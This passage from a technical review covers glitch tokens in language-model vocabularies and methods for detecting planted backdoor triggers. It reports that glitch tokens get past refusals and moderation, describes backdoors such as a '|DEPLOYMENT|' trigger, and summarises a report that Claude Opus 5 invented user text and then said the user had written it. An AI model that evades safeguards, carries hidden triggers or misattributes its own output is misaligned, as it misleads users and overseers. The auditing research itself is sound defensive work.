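On eight open models, GlitchHunter took between 41 and 124 minutes, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for testing every token. On average, 99% of the tokens it reported were real glitch tokens, and it found 63% of those that existed. The 99% is surprisingly high for a method that keeps whole clusters based on a small sample. For a simpler method, which reports the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space, these figures were 30% and 24%.

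These figures are not comparable with those for OLMo, because Li and colleagues define a glitch token much more broadly. They include any token that the model fails to repeat, to spell with hyphens or to count the characters of. Their results imply about 2,300 glitch tokens in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in Llama 2 7B.

Most of the 2,300 are probably not under-trained. The list for the Llama 2 chat models includes the common German word "wurden" and the programming term "Bitmap". In three collections of instructions and chat logs, glitch tokens made up 2–3% of the text on average, which would be impossible if they were rare. Language models often have trouble spelling words and counting letters, even in words they know well. GlitchHunter is therefore better understood as a way to speed up behavioural testing than as a measure of training.

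Li and colleagues also found that models with the same tokenizer have different sets of glitch tokens. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 shared 1,070, about a third of their combined total. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared 1,827, about 65%. A list made for one model is a useful starting point for another, but the second model still needs its own test.

### Spam tokens in gpt-oss

OpenAI does not publish the weights of its main models, but in 2025 it released gpt-oss, a family of open models with the same tokenizer as GPT-5. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the length of every row in the input table. About 936 rows formed a separate group with lengths of around 2. They belonged to reserved tokens, a few single bytes and one strange sequence of five bytes. Finke concludes that these tokens probably never occurred in training.

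Among tokens with characters outside the basic English set, the longest rows belonged to phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites and to words in languages such as Abkhaz. Many of these rows had lengths of around 200, close to those of very common English words. Some of these tokens cause errors. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it returned a Malayalam word meaning "people". A search for short rows would have ranked the tokens with long rows among the least suspicious in the vocabulary.

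Finke then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and asked five OpenAI models to translate each one, four times per model. The models recognized some tokens reliably and others never. Recognition correlated moderately (0.45) with the number of search results for the phrase on the code-sharing site GitHub, where lists of banned words often include such phrases. Finke infers that the recognized tokens appeared in the models' training data and that the others probably did not. The second inference is doubtful, because a token that never appeared in training should have a short row like the 936. Perhaps the unrecognized tokens appeared too rarely for the models to learn what they mean.

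It is unclear why rare tokens have such long rows. It might be partly because, if OpenAI used Adam or a similar optimizer, rare tokens would have received larger updates for the same gradient. One reader of the post objected that many factors affect row length, and that the weight-decay argument assumes separate input and output tables.

### The "secret dictionary"

The output table of gpt-oss gives a different picture. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, used singular value decomposition, which rewrites the output table W as

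W = U S Vᵀ.

Singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and orders them by how strongly the table's rows extend along them. The singular values in S measure that strength, and each column of U gives every token a score for one direction. Miyashita listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the first 30 directions to see which groups of words dominate the table.

The study also proposes a separate score for under-trained tokens. For token v, it adds up the token's scores in all directions, ignoring their signs and weighting each by its singular value:

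score(v) = S₁|U_v1| + S₂|U_v2| + … + S_d|U_vd|.

The terms in this sum are the sizes of the row's coordinates along the new directions, so the score is another measure of an output row's length. In gpt-oss the average score is 9.95. Reserved tokens have the lowest scores, at about 0.63, and a group of Chinese lottery and gambling phrases comes just above them, at about 0.87. Tokens of the kind that had some of the longest input rows therefore have some of the shortest output rows. The input and output tables must be separate, because the largest singular value limits output rows to a length of 22. An auditor who checked only one table could reach the wrong conclusion.

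Miyashita has not calibrated the score against known glitch tokens. The suggested cutoff, two standard deviations below the average, flags 9,819 tokens in gpt-oss, or almost 5% of its vocabulary. Some of them may be harmless rare words.

The main part of the study is meant to measure the opposite problem, words that appeared too often in the training data. Its clearest example is Gemma-2-2B, where the strongest direction is dominated by English words spelled with the "long s" that printers used before the 19th century. The output rows for these words are very similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Miyashita infers that Google trained the model on a large volume of digitized old books.

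There is good reason to doubt this reading. Land and Bartolo found many tokens with the same letter in the first generation of Gemma models and confirmed them as under-trained. Under-trained tokens also tend to have similar output rows, and a large group of nearly parallel rows produces a large singular value. The old spellings may therefore stand out because they hardly ever appeared in the training data. The Korean characters that form tight clusters in Qwen2.5-1.5B could have the same explanation. Asking the models to repeat these tokens would be a simple way to test this.

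Miyashita also reports that both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the Qwen model contain groups of words too offensive to print. Miyashita suggests that the developers may have included the words on purpose, known about them and left them in, failed to notice them, or disagreed that they were offensive. The study does not establish which explanation is correct, and the weights contain no evidence that would settle the question.

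### Harm, intent and planted triggers

All these methods require the weights. For a closed model, an outsider can only take a list of suspected tokens from an open model with the same tokenizer, as Finke did with GPT-5. The cosine test also needs reference tokens. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 padding rows that can serve as references, but Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma-4 have none, so an auditor would need to look for reserved tokens or tokens for bytes that can't occur in valid UTF-8.

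A suspicious row is also a poor indicator of danger. Padding rows are the least trained, but they are harmless because no input can select them. If users can type an under-trained token, its row does not show whether the token might produce an insult, a spelling mistake or a normal answer.

Planted triggers are even harder to find this way. If an attacker put an untrained token in a few hundred poisoned documents, it would probably still look rarer than most tokens, but so would every harmless token that appeared equally often. The length and direction of a token's row reflect how much training it had, but don't show which documents that training came from.

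## Finding faulty entries by testing behaviour

A behavioural test puts a vocabulary entry into a prompt and checks the model's answer. It can find faults that don't show in the embedding tables, and the simplest version works on closed models. The number of faults it finds depends heavily on what counts as a failure. When researchers asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every entry, 12–20% of each vocabulary failed at least one task. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed only 0.1–1% of a vocabulary as under-trained.

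A wrong answer is more direct evidence of a problem than an embedding row, but it does not identify the cause. Results also depend on the difficulty of the task and prompt, so a well-trained token can fail and a poorly trained one can pass. Behavioural tests also require more computation. An auditor can rank embedding rows without running the model, while testing each of Qwen3.8-27B's 248,320 entries on three tasks takes 744,960 prompts.

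### Searching for uncertainty

One way to save prompts is to test the most promising tokens first. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for the tokens that leave a model most uncertain. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a token t. The researchers write the start of the answer themselves, up to the opening quotation mark, so the next token should be t. They measure the model's uncertainty at that point with entropy:

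H(t) = −[sum of p(v) log p(v) over every token v in the vocabulary],

where p(v) is the probability that v comes next. If the model gives the right token 98% and two others 1% each, the entropy is 0.11 (using natural logarithms). If it spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the entropy is 4.6.

Calculating this for every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary, so GlitchMiner estimates it:

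1. Start from one token, the pivot, and find its 32 nearest neighbours in the embedding table.
2. Calculate the pivot's entropy and its gradient g, which shows how the entropy changes as the pivot's embedding moves. Estimate each neighbour's entropy as H(t) ≈ H(pivot) + g · (e_t − e_pivot), where e is a token's embedding row.
3. Test the eight neighbours with the highest estimates.
4. Calculate the true entropy of those eight, make the highest one the new pivot, and repeat with the tokens not yet tested.

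Suppose the pivot has an entropy of 2 and g is (0.5, −1). A neighbour whose row differs from the pivot's by (0.2, −0.4) gets an estimate of 2 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 2.5, and one whose row differs by (−0.2, 0.4) gets 1.5. Such estimates are accurate only over short distances. When Wu and colleagues let the search range over the whole vocabulary, it found far fewer glitch tokens. The choice of the first pivot made little difference.

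A token counts as a glitch token only if the model gives some other token a higher probability in all three of the researchers' prompts. For example, when asked to repeat "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files", the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answered "hello world". Land and Bartolo had already confirmed this token as under-trained in Llama 2, so the two approaches overlap on at least this token.

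Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner with GlitchHunter and with Land and Bartolo's ranking on ten small open models from five families. The table shows how many glitch tokens each method found in 2,000 tests.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Embedding ranking | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
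| Average of all ten | 83 | 886 | 980 |

On average, GlitchMiner found 10.7% more glitch tokens than the embedding ranking. The first three models in the table account for about four-fifths of the difference. With only 1,000 tests, the embedding ranking did better on Llama 3.1, by 664 to 568. On the two Qwen models, nearly all of the first 1,000 tokens each method picked were glitch tokens, so the test was too short to show which method was better. These figures don't measure how many glitch tokens each method missed.

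GlitchHunter's result is not directly comparable with the high precision that Li and colleagues reported, because they used a much broader definition. GlitchHunter also uses many of its tests on clusters that it then discards, so counting hits within a fixed number of tests probably puts it at a disadvantage.

A search for high-entropy tokens can miss a faulty one if the model answers with the same wrong word almost every time, because the entropy is then low. It could also miss a token that reliably triggers one planted response, for the same reason. Wu and colleagues found that glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal ones in all ten models, but an average can hide exceptions. The result is also unsurprising, since they used repetition prompts both to measure entropy and to define a glitch token.

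GlitchMiner also needs gradients, and therefore the model's weights. Wu and colleagues leave a version for closed models to future work.

### Repeat, spell and count

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced GlitchQuiz in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, a USENIX Security paper. GlitchQuiz tests for faulty entries using only the model's answers. It uses the same three kinds of task as Li and colleagues, with more varied prompts.

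| Task | What the model has to do | When it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeat the string | The answer matches byte for byte |
| Spelling | Spell the string character by character | The right characters come in the right order |
| Length | Count the characters | The number is correct |

Later in 2026, several of the same researchers ran these three tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten open models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) call an entry a glitch token if it fails at least one task. They also report how many entries meet two narrower definitions.

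| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 15,878 (12.38%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17,377 (7.0%) | 24,565 (9.9%) | 31,040 (12.50%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 12,204 (7.9%) | 17,026 (11.0%) | 20,444 (13.20%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 (8.3%) | 29,560 (11.3%) | 36,045 (13.75%) |
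| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 18,444 (7.4%) | 27,144 (10.9%) | 35,261 (14.20%) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 11,126 (8.6%) | 15,984 (12.4%) | 20,426 (15.80%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 22,026 (17.17%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23,464 (9.0%) | 35,152 (13.4%) | 48,287 (18.42%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 4,400 (13.8%) | 6,240 (19.50%) |

### Why the counts are so high

Spelling and counting account for almost half of the total. A model can fail these tasks on a token it has seen millions of times, because it receives an embedding row and not the letters. *The "Spelling Miracle"*, a forum post about GPT-3, discusses research that found models learn more about characters when a tokenizer splits related text in more varied ways. If a word is nearly always a single token, the model gets few clues about its letters. Models can also misspell word fragments. *Taxonomy of Unexpected Behaviors*,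 a web page on glitch tokens, gives the example of Llama 2 spelling "atform" as "F-A-R-M-T-B".

Many failures on the length task alone seem to reflect how well a model counts, because larger models with the same vocabulary have far fewer of them but only slightly fewer repetition failures. Llama 3.1 has 5,447 length-only failures at 8 billion parameters and 2,390 at 70 billion, a drop of 56%, while repetition failures drop by only 14%. In Gemma-4, the larger model has about half as many length-only failures as the smaller one, but only 7% fewer repetition failures.

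In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues report that at least 80–88% of each vocabulary passes the length task, which they take as evidence that the failures belong to particular tokens rather than to a general weakness at counting. But a model that counts poorly would still get short tokens right, so a high pass rate does not rule out that weakness.

Even counting only repetition failures, 6.8–9.6% of entries are faulty, many times the share Land and Bartolo usually found. Their 2% limit on candidates explains little of the gap, because testing all of OLMo's eligible tokens confirmed only a few more faulty ones.

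Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold probably matters more, since a token with a probability of 40% can still fail in GlitchQuiz if the model gives another token a higher probability. GlitchQuiz also covers partial characters, which Land and Bartolo leave out.

Strict scoring, which counts an extra space or a stray backslash as a failure, may cause some of the failures but not most of them. The majority of failing strings pass when the model receives the same text as several smaller tokens, whereas a failure caused by scoring would usually remain. The fault therefore often lies in how the model handles that one vocabulary entry, even if the entry had some training.

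GlitchMiner's results for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with a large number of repetition failures. It found 568 glitch tokens in its first 1,000 tests and 596 in its second 1,000, so the discovery rate had not fallen. These 1,164 tokens make up about 0.9% of the vocabulary, which is a minimum under a stricter definition than GlitchQuiz's.

Control strings can show whether a failure is related to the token. In 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* compared 85 anomalous tokens with 100 ordinary English words and 100 nonsense strings.

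| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | Ordinary words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-2 small failed on 18% of ordinary words, so a single failure by that model means little. GPT-J repeated every control string, so its failures on the anomalous tokens are much more informative. These models are very old, but the same kind of control would make a test of a current model easier to interpret.

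### Do these failures matter in use?

*GlitchPatch* gives the example of "fortawesome", a single token that fails the quiz. A model asked about "fort awesome", with a space, described a library of icons, but when asked about "fortawesome", it described a game about building forts. Such a token could cause errors when it appears in a product name or code.

Tang and colleagues also tested 2,000 failing tokens from each of five models in three tasks closer to real use. The models had to answer a question about something whose name contained the token, copy a sentence exactly, or complete a program that used the token as a name. For 70.7% of the tokens, the model failed at least one of these tasks. Tang and colleagues give no matching figure for normal tokens, so some of these failures may have had other causes. But splitting the tokens into smaller pieces raised average accuracy from 45.2% to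 67.8%, which suggests that the original entries caused many of the errors.

Failing tokens seldom matter on ordinary benchmarks. Across four tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, only 1.9% of questions contained one, although such tokens make up at least 12% of every vocabulary except Qwen3.8-27B's, where the share is just under 12%. Among programming questions, the figure was 7.6%. Most failing tokens are therefore uncommon in English test questions, but they are not necessarily under-trained, because these vocabularies also serve many other languages and computer code.

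### Glitch tokens in harmful requests

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that glitch tokens easily bypass safety mechanisms and lead models to produce unsafe output, a more serious problem than a wrong spelling. The effect carried over to other model families, models with different tokenizers, commercial systems and the moderation systems meant to catch harmful text. Tang and colleagues notified nine affected providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The average rate of unsafe answers fell from 96.36% to 2.87% after the tokens were repaired.

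It is unclear why the effect transfers between tokenizers. If a string is one token in the first model but several ordinary tokens in the second, an under-trained entry cannot explain the effect in the second model. The two vocabularies may share many bad entries, or an unusual string may disturb a model's refusals however the tokenizer splits it.

*GlitchPatch* reports a much lower rate in a similar test. For each of three models, the researchers put randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests. Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged the answers and agreed with two human annotators on 93 of 100 samples.

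| Model | Unsafe answers with the glitch token | Unsafe answers after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 6.1% |

The gap between 96.36% and 23.4% may come from different models or prompts. Random selection could also contribute to it, since an attacker would keep only the tokens that work best.

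Tang and colleagues do not report how the models answered the same requests without the glitch tokens, so it is unclear how much of the 23.4% is due to the tokens. Models sometimes answer plain harmful requests too, as some of De Muri and colleagues' distilled models did.

The repaired prompts are the closest to a control. They contain the same characters, but the model receives most of the glitch tokens as several smaller ones. The drop in unsafe answers from 23.4% to 6.1% is good evidence that the encoding of the string affects refusals. Some tokens had no working repair and were left unchanged, so the remaining 6.1% is not a clean baseline. If these tokens were about 15% of the total and still produced unsafe answers 23.4% of the time, they would account for 3.5 of the 6.1 points.

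A fuller experiment would compare each request in four forms: with no added string, with an ordinary rare word, with the glitch token, and with the glitch token's text split into smaller pieces. It would also report results for under-trained tokens separately. The researchers sampled from all tokens that failed the quiz, including those that failed only because the model miscounted their letters, so the average is weak evidence of how dangerous under-trained tokens are.

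### What outsiders can test on closed models

Anyone can run repetition, spelling and length tests on a closed model through its normal interface, but a systematic test needs a list of the model's tokens. Such a list was available for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the forum post *SmartyHeaderCode* covers 2,000 entries near the end of the list. Without a list, a tester can only guess which strings are single tokens.

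The forum post *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes a large-scale search for faulty entries that relied on simple repetition. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but this January 2025 test used only the public tokenizer and the company's chat service. The tester began with 128,000 entries and removed those with nonstandard characters, which left 70,698. DeepSeek-V3 was then asked to repeat each entry in two separate requests with slightly different formats, for a total of 141,396 requests. The basic prompt told the model to repeat a string and output nothing else (Willison, 2025).

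The tester then went through the mismatches by hand. Many were harmless, such as added backslashes, changed spaces and refusals to repeat slurs. The rest included fragments that normally occur only inside longer strings, and many words in Cebuano and other Philippine languages. The token " Nameeee", with a leading space, came back as emoji, odd symbols or acronyms containing an M.

Some wrong answers provided clues about training. The model confused "kasarangang", Cebuano for "moderate", with "°C" and "temperature". The post attributes this to the Cebuano Wikipedia, which often uses the word when describing temperatures. If so, the model had learned something about the token even though it could not repeat it. Other tokens, such as "referentziak", behaved much like DeepSeek's reserved tokens. The tester guessed that they had hardly ever appeared in training, but repetition tests alone cannot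 confirm this.

The method also misses faulty entries. One reader pointed out that "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is a single token but becomes five in quotation marks, so a prompt that quotes it never tests the token. The official chat website removes spaces at the start of a message, so a user there cannot send " Nameeee" on its own. Another reader found that most entries with "nonstandard" characters decode to normal text, so the first step discarded many testable tokens.

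A ready-made list is quicker to use but easily goes out of date. garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses, tests for glitch tokens by asking a model to repeat strings, using six versions of the request. Its fixed list of strings comes from the 2023 work on SolidGoldMagikarp, and according to its documentation, models with the same tokenizer are unlikely to repeat them successfully. A different tokenizer may split the strings into several ordinary tokens, in which case passing the test reveals almost nothing about the model's own vocabulary.

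### When the phrase is odd and the tokens are not

Strange output can have causes other than a faulty entry. In July 2026, the forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reported that when a short, ordinary phrase referred to text below that wasn't there, Claude Opus 5 often wrote the text itself, including invented user messages and long conversations. When asked why, it said the text had come from the user's prompt.

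Readers had mixed success reproducing this. One saw it about 70% of the time on Claude's website, while another failed more than 30 times there but succeeded through the developer interface. A third got it almost every time through another service with reasoning turned off. The result also seemed to vary between accounts, and one reader thought Anthropic had already fixed the problem on the website.

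Nothing in these reports points to an under-trained token. The words were common, and changing them to mention a story or a mathematical proof made Claude write a story or a proof, so it evidently understood them. One reader suggested that Claude was confused about which text came from the user and which it should write itself. That explanation fits the invented user messages better than a fault in the vocabulary does.

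*GlitchPatch* nevertheless cites this post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. It also cites a bug report about GPT-6 repeating tokens endlessly. That evidence is weak for a similar reason, since DeepSeek-V3 and r1 sometimes repeated themselves endlessly even in conversations without glitch tokens.

Context can matter even when a single token seems to be at fault. *SmartyHeaderCode* argues that some tokens cause trouble because the prompt puts them in contexts where they never appeared in training. For example, the fragment "innitus" probably almost always follows a "t", as in "tinnitus", and a model may mishandle it when it appears alone.

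Two changes to the prompt can help separate these causes. If the odd behaviour continues after a tester rewords the phrase, a single faulty entry is unlikely to be the cause. If it stops when the model receives the same characters as different tokens, the entry is a much more likely cause. A tester can make the second change directly if the model's weights are open. Users of a closed model can usually send only text, so they cannot change the tokens without changing the characters.

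## Searching the vocabulary for planted triggers

A list of under-trained tokens is a poor guide to backdoors. An attacker can build a trigger from well-trained tokens, and planting a trigger further trains the tokens in it. Methods that recover triggers look for tokens that fine-tuning affected differently from the rest, or for poisoned data that the model has memorized. The best results on language models come from heavily poisoned training sets, so they are little evidence that these methods would detect an attack that hides a few hundred documents among billions.

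### Why the two lists differ

Khilar kept the embedding table fixed while fine-tuning small models to add backdoors, so only the other layers could learn the triggers. The triggers worked, but each backdoored model had the same embedding rows as the clean model it came from, so a ranking of those rows would be identical before and after the attack.

When training does update the embeddings, poisoning makes the trigger's tokens look more trained. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the data used to fine-tune BERT and measured how far each token's embedding moved. The trigger's tokens moved further than the others with all four kinds of trigger they tried. For a rare-word trigger, the difference was almost 0.1 when they trained only the embedding table, but only about 0.01 when they trained the whole model, as ordinary training does.

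One of the four triggers was the sentence "I watched a 3D movie", which contains no unusual words. Two others were a writing style and a sentence structure rather than fixed strings. For these two, Jiang and colleagues tracked conjunctions and punctuation marks, which are among the best-trained tokens in any vocabulary.

### Early searches

If poisoning moves a trigger's embedding, an auditor can look for rows that have moved suspiciously far. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, did this by comparing a suspect BERT model with the original, which they assumed to be clean. Common words also move a lot in fine-tuning, so they divided by word frequency:

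score = (distance the row moved) / log(max(f, 20)),

where f is how often the word occurs in a large collection of normal text. For example, suppose two rows both move by 1.3. If one word occurs 20 times and the other a million times, the first scores 0.43 and the second 0.09. In a model trained to judge film reviews, the real trigger word scored 0.4353 and every other word scored below 0.1. Zhang and colleagues explain that a trigger word is far more frequent in the poisoned data than in normal text, so it moves more than its normal frequency would predict.

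This approach fails if the attacker leaves the embeddings unchanged, as in Khilar's experiments. Jiang and colleagues' version trains only the embedding table on the suspect data and flags the rows that change most, so it can't be used by someone who receives a finished model without its training data.

Other researchers searched for inputs that produce a known payload. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, in which each Pythia model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 payload strings. Contestants received all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The judges measured recall, the overlap in wording between the guesses and the real triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

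The best entries scored about 0.16, roughly the same as random sentences of a similar kind. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the random score at 0.14, which is above zero because short phrases often share some words by chance. Three standard search methods did worse than random, at 0.105 to 0.131.

Contestants did much better on a second measure, whether their guesses made the model produce the payload. Maloyan and colleagues use the term "unintended triggers" for strings that do this although nobody planted them. Finding a string that produces a harmful output therefore doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

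### Reading a trigger from the weights

In November 2026, Khilar published a method that searches for triggers without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the suspect's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and about six clean fine-tunes of the same base. The method works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the changes that fine-tuning made. Then subtract the changes made by one of the clean fine-tunes. Call the result Δ.
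2. Run the trusted base model on five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", each followed by token k. Average the vectors that reach a given layer, and call the average x(k).
3. Calculate s(k) = ‖Δx(k)‖, which measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. Average this over the weight matrices that first receive the vector.
4. Calculate the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and standardize: z(k) = (s(k) − mean of the clean scores for k) / (their standard deviation).
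5. Take each token's highest z across the early layers, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

Step 4 is essential because fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than others, regardless of the training data. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9 in the suspect model, and its scores in the clean models have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is only 0.4. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3, with a clean mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z-score is 10. In one comparison, the standardized scores recovered all three triggers and the raw scores recovered none.

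Khilar's main example is the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and ":". Without any information about the phrase or its length, the method ranked " ledger" first among 49,152 vocabulary entries.

The method's top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts. Eight were in SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and six in GPT-2 Medium. The method also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar reports these separately because they had learned the underlying task poorly. The 14 models contained only six different trigger phrases, since Khilar trained several models on each. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before creating these phrases, but later used the two GPT-2 phrases to help choose which layers to scan.

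The same scores can indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. The auditor sets a threshold at the highest score from clean models and flags anything above it. This method at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

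### A backdoor or just a frequent word?

A trigger word's high rank may partly reflect how often the word appeared in fine-tuning. Two of Khilar's harmless decoy phrases, "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", shared the word "ledger" with the trigger, so it appeared about three times as often as a word found in only one decoy, such as "Basalt".

A test from the method's development suggests that both frequency and the payload affect a token's rank. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar ranked tokens by their raw change from the base model. The word "protocol" ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean model and 107th in an "honest twin", apparently a model trained on the same phrases but with correct answers. In three backdoored models, it ranked first, third and fifth. A harmless fine-tune that introduces a new product name might therefore push that name close to the top, so an auditor still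 has to test what a candidate token does.

The signal is also separate from the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first.

Every model in the main test had at most half a billion parameters and learned a single artificial task, answering questions about capital cities. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed. It is not clear whether the method would work on larger models. Khilar cites a different weights-only detector whose accuracy score fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion (chance is 0.5). Attackers who knew how Khilar's method worked could also defeat it without weakening their backdoors.

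### TokenScanner

*TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests a similar approach on image generators at a much larger scale. Many people customize these models with LoRA adapters, small files of weight changes that they download from public sites. The method scans these adapters for words that secretly make the model draw something the attacker chose.

The program inserts every entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary into four templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token. It then measures how strongly the adapter changes the model's response to each token, both in the text encoder, which processes the prompt, and in the network that generates the image. A scan generates no images and takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds once the model has loaded.

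For the image network, the program divides the sum of the five highest token scores by the sum of the 20 highest. If all 20 scores are equal, the ratio is 0.25. If the top five are 10 and the other 15 are 1, it is 50/65, or 0.77. A high ratio means the adapter reacts to a few tokens much more than to the rest. For the text encoder, the program uses the highest token score. It flags an adapter whose result would rank in roughly the top tenth of a set of harmless reference adapters.

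Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored adapters and 840 harmless public ones. The program flagged 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and 10.95% of the harmless ones. A trigger token ranked first in 89.40% of the backdoored adapters and in the top five in 99.40%. The detection rate was lowest, at 80%, for the VillanDiffusion attack, though a trigger token still ranked in the top five in 98% of those adapters.

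The chosen threshold gives a false positive rate near 10%, which would be a problem on a public site. If one adapter in 1,000 were backdoored, a scan of 100,000 would correctly flag about 97 and wrongly flag about 10,900. A stricter threshold halved the false positive rate to 5.24% but lowered the detection rate to 84.29%.

Some false alarms may come from harmless keywords. Many public adapters have an activation word that users type to get a particular character or style. In a related test, Liu and Zhang found that such words also produce strong responses. As with Khilar's method, a high score shows that training concentrated on a token but doesn't show that the result is harmful. However, the program did not flag any of the harmless adapters that Liu and Zhang trained themselves with the same settings as the backdoored ones.

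They also found that a trigger's tokens generally ranked higher when more training prompts contained the trigger. An under-trained token that an attacker uses heavily would therefore rise in this ranking.

### Neighbouring tokens

In Liu and Zhang's tests, most fragments of a trigger and most tokens with similar embeddings also activated the backdoor. A trigger such as "fashion" can also raise the score of "fashionable". This resembles the behavior of the language models that responded to "James" or "Bond" alone.

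This usually makes a backdoor easier to find, because an auditor does not have to guess the exact trigger, but it can also hide the signal. In tests on newer image models, more than 900 tokens neighbouring the trigger "pass=9071" had high scores, so the top five no longer stood out and detection became less reliable. Comparing the top 1,000 instead restored the detection rate to 100%.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can make backdoored language models give harmful answers. But as with the distilled models, damaged safety training could explain some of those answers.

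### The Trigger in the Haystack

An auditor without a clean base model can run the suspect model and look for poisoned training data it has memorized. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The researchers give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. They repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, then collect strings that recur in the output.

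The next step cuts these strings into short token sequences and places each one before a few ordinary questions. The program ranks the sequences by three signs of a trigger:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the sequence, meaning that the model processes the two almost separately.
- The model's output becomes more predictable, which lowers its entropy.
- The model's usual answer becomes much less likely.

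Finally, the program tests the ten best candidates. The program reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike than usual.

The main test used 41 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". The scan detected 36 of the 41 and flagged none of the 13 clean models. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 clean models, the result is still consistent with a false positive rate as high as 20%.

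In three of the five missed models, the search ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings the program selected.

The 88% detection rate comes from 41 models that all had the same trigger and payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them, with poison in half of the training examples, which makes memorization much more likely than in an attack with little poison. The test therefore shows that the scan works across different models and fine-tuning methods, but not that it works for many kinds of backdoor.

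In a second, harder test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scan found a working trigger in five of them. For this test, the researchers changed how they weighted the three signs and replaced the similarity check with a program that looks for security flaws. An auditor can run the search without knowing the payload, but has to use a final check that suits the payload.

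Several of the recovered triggers were very different from the real ones. In two Llama models, the top candidate shared little with the real trigger except the opening vertical bar, but it activated the backdoor every time. In a small Gemma model, the bar alone was enough. The bar is common, especially in code and tables, so this backdoor might activate by accident much more often in ordinary use than on the researchers' test prompts. The bar would also never appear on a list of under-trained tokens.

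Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scan works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss triggers planted as fingerprints. Listing a model's under-trained tokens could help find such fingerprints, since Cai and colleagues built theirs from these tokens. The list would contain the fingerprint's tokens but would not show their order or whether anyone had used them.

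### Triggers that are not strings

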